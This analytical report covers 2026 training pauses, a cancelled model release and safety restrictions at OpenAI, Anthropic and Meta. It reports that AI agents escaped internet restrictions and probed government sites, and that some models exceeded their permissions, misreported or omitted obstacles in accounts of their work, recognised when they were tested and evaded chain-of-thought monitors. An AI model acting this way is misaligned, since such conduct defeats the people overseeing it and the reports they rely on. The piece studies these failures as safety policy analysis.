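OpenAI paused again in September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, writes that the company announced the decision hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) gives a different trigger, an agent that got around internet restrictions during a training run and reached a public chatbot. This pause was broader than the July one because it also covered tool use by the most capable models, so it restricted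 agents doing research as well as models in training.

OpenAI resumed work on October 1, after 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That puts the start of the pause on September 20. (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the chatbot incident to September 2, which would mean that OpenAI waited more than two weeks before pausing.)

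OpenAI had said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. During the pause, it had teams of agents look for ways out of its research systems, fixed the weaknesses they found, and improved its monitoring and its ability to shut agents down. It now bars internet access when training its frontier models.

OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met its condition. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes.

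OpenAI disclosed the restart on October 23, three weeks after it happened. A rival that had stopped training to match OpenAI could have lost three weeks of training before learning of the restart.

The pause doesn't seem to have had a lasting effect on automation. Agent use at OpenAI rose sharply in October, though some of that rise may be a rebound, since the pause covered the last third of September.

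### A cancelled release

MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 for ChatGPT Users a Week After Declaring 'Code Red'* (2025) recounts that OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, only a month after GPT-5.1 and about a week after Altman's "code red" over Google's progress. In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned October launch.

Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, tended to exceed its permissions, and in some tests misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described safety as a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

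OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at an awkward time. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 the same day, just before OpenAI's annual developer conference. Of the year's delays, this one is the best evidence that a lab can resist release pressure.

OpenAI gave up an upgrade, but it still had a recent flagship to sell, since GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month. It also sold GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model from the same generation, and kept GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for further training. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on when in October OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra.

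By then, OpenAI had fallen behind competitors on some tests. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it on an overall index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and launched at a lower price per token. Even GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on that index, with 62 points to Fable 5.2's 65.

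OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists the new model's input and output prices at 20% below GPT-6 Astra's. The cut looks like a response to competition, but OpenAI may also have passed on a saving, since the model needs fewer tokens for the same work.

It's less clear that GPT-6.2 Astra fixed the problems that had held back GPT-6.1. According to OpenAI's safety report, as quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That resembles one of Jain's objections to GPT-6.1. The new model also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, so its scores may overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use.

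The fault may have been much milder in GPT-6.2, or OpenAI may have accepted a fault in November that it had rejected in September. Results for both models on the same honesty tests would help show which explanation is right.

### Smaller pauses at Anthropic and Meta

In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. At the end of August, it said it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A training environment is a set of simulated tasks that a model practises on during reinforcement learning. Anthropic kept releasing models, including Opus 5.5 in September, and the pause didn't prevent the roughly twofold speed-up that METR found in its autumn review.

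Even less is known about the delay at Meta. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, said in September that it had held back a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He said this while suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to make the delay sound significant.

### Where the restricted chips went

OpenAI's September report on research acceleration has the best data on how a restriction affects work inside a lab. It covers the computing power used for certain reinforcement learning work before and after the security rules of August 7. In the week after the rules, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the fall.

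OpenAI doesn't say how large Astra's share was, but these three figures are enough to work it out. If a is Astra's share before the restriction,

0.172 × (1 − a) = 0.85 × 0.592 × a

so a is about 0.25. For every 100 chips in the data before the restriction, the allocation changed roughly like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
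| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

A restriction that removed more than half of Astra's chips therefore cut the total by only about 2%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* concludes that the compute "moved rather than stopped", and notes that this happened at a company that wanted the restriction to work. Researchers at a lab that resented such a rule would have at least as much reason to find other uses for the chips.

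The data cover only one week and one kind of training. The 59.2% was a further fall after the July shutdown had already disrupted Astra's training, so a quarter may not have been Astra's normal share.

The number of chips in use is also an imperfect measure of progress. Researchers had been using those chips for Astra, presumably because they thought that was the best use. If a chip working on another model advances research half as much as one working on Astra, the total value of the work in the table falls by 14%, even though the number of chips in use falls by only 2%. The loss could be smaller if a training method discovered on an older model also works on Astra, because researchers can apply it once the restriction ends.

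The July shutdown, by contrast, disabled a service that many kinds of training relied on, and reinforcement learning compute fell sharply while teams adapted to the new rules. Comparing the two cases suggests that a limit on shared systems can reduce research, at least for a few weeks, while a limit on one model mostly redirects it.

A rule would probably have to cover a lab's total research compute, or its use of agents, to slow the automation of AI research much. A rule that covered only the most capable model would leave about three-quarters of the chips in OpenAI's data untouched, and researchers would put most of the rest to other uses. They would also keep their older agents. OpenAI's record for experiments per experimenter dates from August, when the restrictions were in force. The September pause came closer to a broad rule than the August restrictions did, but it lasted only 11 days.

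OpenAI says discussions about pacing should include what to do with restricted compute. A lab could decide in advance to use any chips freed by a restriction for safety research. OpenAI did something similar when it moved safety and alignment work into its new, more secure systems first.

### What the safeguards cost

OpenAI also accepted a permanent increase in compute use. AI monitors now check its more capable models during reinforcement learning and any tests that involve tools, and for Astra they check all tool use. OpenAI estimates that this uses extra compute equal to about 20% of the inference compute being monitored, which is a smaller share of the company's total compute than some press accounts might suggest. If half of a lab's research compute went to monitored inference, the monitors would add 10% to the total.

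A lab with a fixed number of chips would have to cut its monitored work by about 17% to make room for the monitoring, since 1 / 1.2 is 0.83. If the lab's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates the world's capacity did, it would recover the loss in about six weeks.

Rebuilding its research systems may have been a bigger burden for OpenAI. The company says this took substantial engineering work and delayed frontier research, but gives no figures. Staff costs have also risen. The 77% rise in documented safety and alignment work by September was the largest absolute increase of any major research area at the company, and OpenAI reports that growth sped up after the July attack. Only the time of researchers who moved from other areas is taken directly from capabilities work.

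Monitoring may also become less effective for the same amount of compute. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading the reasoning they write out as they work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra evaded this kind of monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra did. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects progress to depend increasingly on how far labs can trust their monitors. If he is right, the main burden of safety will be the time a lab spends waiting until it trusts its monitors, and a 20% share of compute will be minor by comparison.

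### Restraint that depends on rivals

Where the length is known, the year's delays lasted between 11 days and about seven weeks, so none of them tested whether a lab would wait six months while its rivals continued. Most also followed security incidents, when carrying on as normal could have hurt business too. Asianet Newsable notes that Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks, and that a Senate subcommittee would soon hold a hearing on rogue agents. Under those conditions, even a company that cared only about money might have held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

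Anthropic has been more open about how far competition limits what it will do alone. In February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

If every lab adopted this rule, none would have to pause when the leaders were close together, which is when release pressure is strongest. A lab that was well ahead might pause, but only until the others caught up. If rivals kept gaining 14 ECI points a year, they would close a three-point gap in about 11 weeks. Anthropic can still pause voluntarily under the new policy, as it did with some of its training that summer.

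In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for the industry to slow down together. It proposed placing outside evaluators inside labs, coordinating the pace of progress, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed on its own only to the outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These commitments fit the view that competition keeps labs from slowing down, since outside evaluators delay a lab only a little, but slowing down alone could put it far behind its rivals.

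Pachocki made a similar appeal a week earlier. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until labs had shared safety standards, which he wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce.

Pachocki also argued for continuing quickly because people may need much smarter models to defend against dangerous ones. Kahn finds this circular, since it means countering the danger of powerful AI by building more of it. A lab could slow its training in general and still build defensive tools, so the argument isn't necessarily contradictory, but every lab could use it as an excuse to exempt its own work from a slowdown.

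Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* treats the timing of his call for a general slowdown as suspicious, because cheaper models from DeepSeek, Google, Meta and others were putting pressure on OpenAI's prices. A slowdown could certainly help a company whose rivals were catching up. But the call wasn't only talk, since OpenAI had also restricted its own work by then, and it cancelled a release three weeks later.

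Zuckerberg's example of the Muse delay suggests that labs can decide for themselves when to wait. His view has some support from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic also held back work without an industry-wide agreement. But a lab gives up much less by delaying a few weeks after something has gone wrong than it would in the sustained slowdown Pachocki has in mind.

President Trump objects on different grounds, saying after he met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in September that the United States was far ahead of China and was not going to be "putting on brakes". That is a reason for American labs not to slow down alone, but it has less force against an agreement that includes China, which is why Pachocki wants coordination between countries as well as companies. Trump and Xi agreed to share information about AI dangers, but that is far from an agreement on the pace of development.

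Any such agreement would also need a way to check that labs complied. OpenAI restarted training three weeks before it told the public, so an outsider relying on its announcements would not have known until then. Its chips were nearly as busy after the August restriction as before, so the restriction would hardly have shown up in its total use of computing power. Evaluators inside the labs could see both changes, but could report them only if the labs allowed it.
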